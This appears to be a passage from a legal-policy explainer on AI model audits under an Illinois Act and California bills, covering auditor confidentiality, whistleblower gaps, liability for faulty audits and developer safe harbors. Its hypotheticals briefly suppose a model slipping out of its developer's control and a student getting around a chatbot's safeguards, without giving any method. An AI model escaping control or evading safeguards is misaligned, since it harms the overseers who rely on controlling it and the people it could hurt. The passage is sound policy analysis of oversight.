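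### Secrecy and whistleblowing at audit firms

A hired evaluator who stays within the agreed scope faces little risk under anti-hacking law, because the developer has authorized the work. But the contract may restrict what the evaluator can disclose. The Illinois General Assembly let developers impose confidentiality requirements on auditors, with no exception for warnings to public officials.

Suppose an employee of an audit firm finds records showing that a developer concealed a dangerous loss of control over its model. Her manager leaves this out of the audit report to keep the client, and she wants to tell the Attorney General. The Illinois Act bars developers from using a contract to silence a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. It also bars them from retaliating.

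The Act defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but does not specify the employer. Read literally, this could include someone at an outside firm that tests models for dangerous behavior. It fits less well for a compliance auditor, whose job is to check whether the developer followed the rules. The rest of the section suggests that the term refers to the developer's own staff. For example, developers must tell covered employees about their rights, through a workplace notice or in writing each year, and large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. A court would probably conclude that auditors' staff are not covered.

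The Act gives even covered employees limited help against retaliation. It does not list retaliation among the violations that carry civil penalties, and it gives individuals no right to sue under it. Victims would have to rely on other laws, such as the state's general Whistleblower Act, which remains in force. The Act also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts reports made under section 30 from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. The legislature should correct the section number before someone requests a whistleblower's report.

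The auditor's employee could report a critical safety incident through the channel that Illinois must create for the public, but the Act does not protect her from a claim that she broke her confidentiality agreement.

California has a similar gap. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing the bill. AB 1405 would protect the employee in the example if she reported her manager for a dishonest audit, but neither law clearly protects her from the developer if she reports what it concealed, though general whistleblower laws might. Legislators could make her protection clear by returning to the approach in SB 1047, which counted contractors who assess the risk of critical harm as employees.

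### Who is liable when an audit is wrong

The Illinois General Assembly set no penalties for auditors but left existing legal rights and remedies in place, so ordinary contract, negligence and fraud law would decide most cases.

The developer is more likely than anyone else to win a claim against a careless auditor. If the auditor fails to notice that the developer's staff skipped a promised test, and the state later penalizes the developer for skipping it, the developer could argue that the auditor breached their contract. The auditor would reply that the developer knew, or should have known, what its own staff had done. The contract may also limit how much the auditor has to pay.

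Members of the public would find it much harder to win. If the missing test concerned biological weapons and someone later used the model to make a pathogen, an injured person would first have to show that the auditor owed them a duty of care. US courts have generally been reluctant to hold careless financial auditors liable to everyone who might rely on their reports. The injured person would also have to show that a correct report would probably have prevented the harm, which is difficult because Illinois does not require a developer to withdraw a model after an unfavorable audit.

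An evaluator that tests the model directly may be more exposed to liability. If it wrongly reports that a biological filter works, and the developer releases the model because of that report, the mistake is easier to connect to any resulting harm. Evaluators can limit this risk by stating exactly which version they tested, for how long and with what tools, so that nobody can reasonably treat a narrow test as proof of safety.

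Fear of lawsuits could drive small evaluators out of the field. A $50 million judgment would bankrupt Harrow, the invented nonprofit with an income of $4 million. But full immunity would remove one of the few reasons for a paid auditor to be careful. Brundage and colleagues recommend a sensible compromise, which is to protect evaluators only if they follow established good practice. Courts would struggle to apply this condition until the field agrees on what good practice is, so a legislature could begin with specific duties, such as keeping records and disclosing limits on access.

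#### Protection for developers who pass

"Safe harbor" can also mean protection for a developer whose product passes an outside check. The first version of California's SB 813 offered this protection. Under the final law, some audits are relevant in court but not conclusive. In Illinois, passing the annual audit gives a developer no special defense against an injured person's lawsuit.

Protection for researchers and protection for developers have very different effects. If the student finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards, protection for researchers makes it easier to publish the flaw. Protection for developers could instead defeat a lawsuit by someone harmed through that flaw, because the product had passed an audit before anyone discovered the flaw. Injured people who could not sue the developer would then have more reason to sue the auditor that approved its product.
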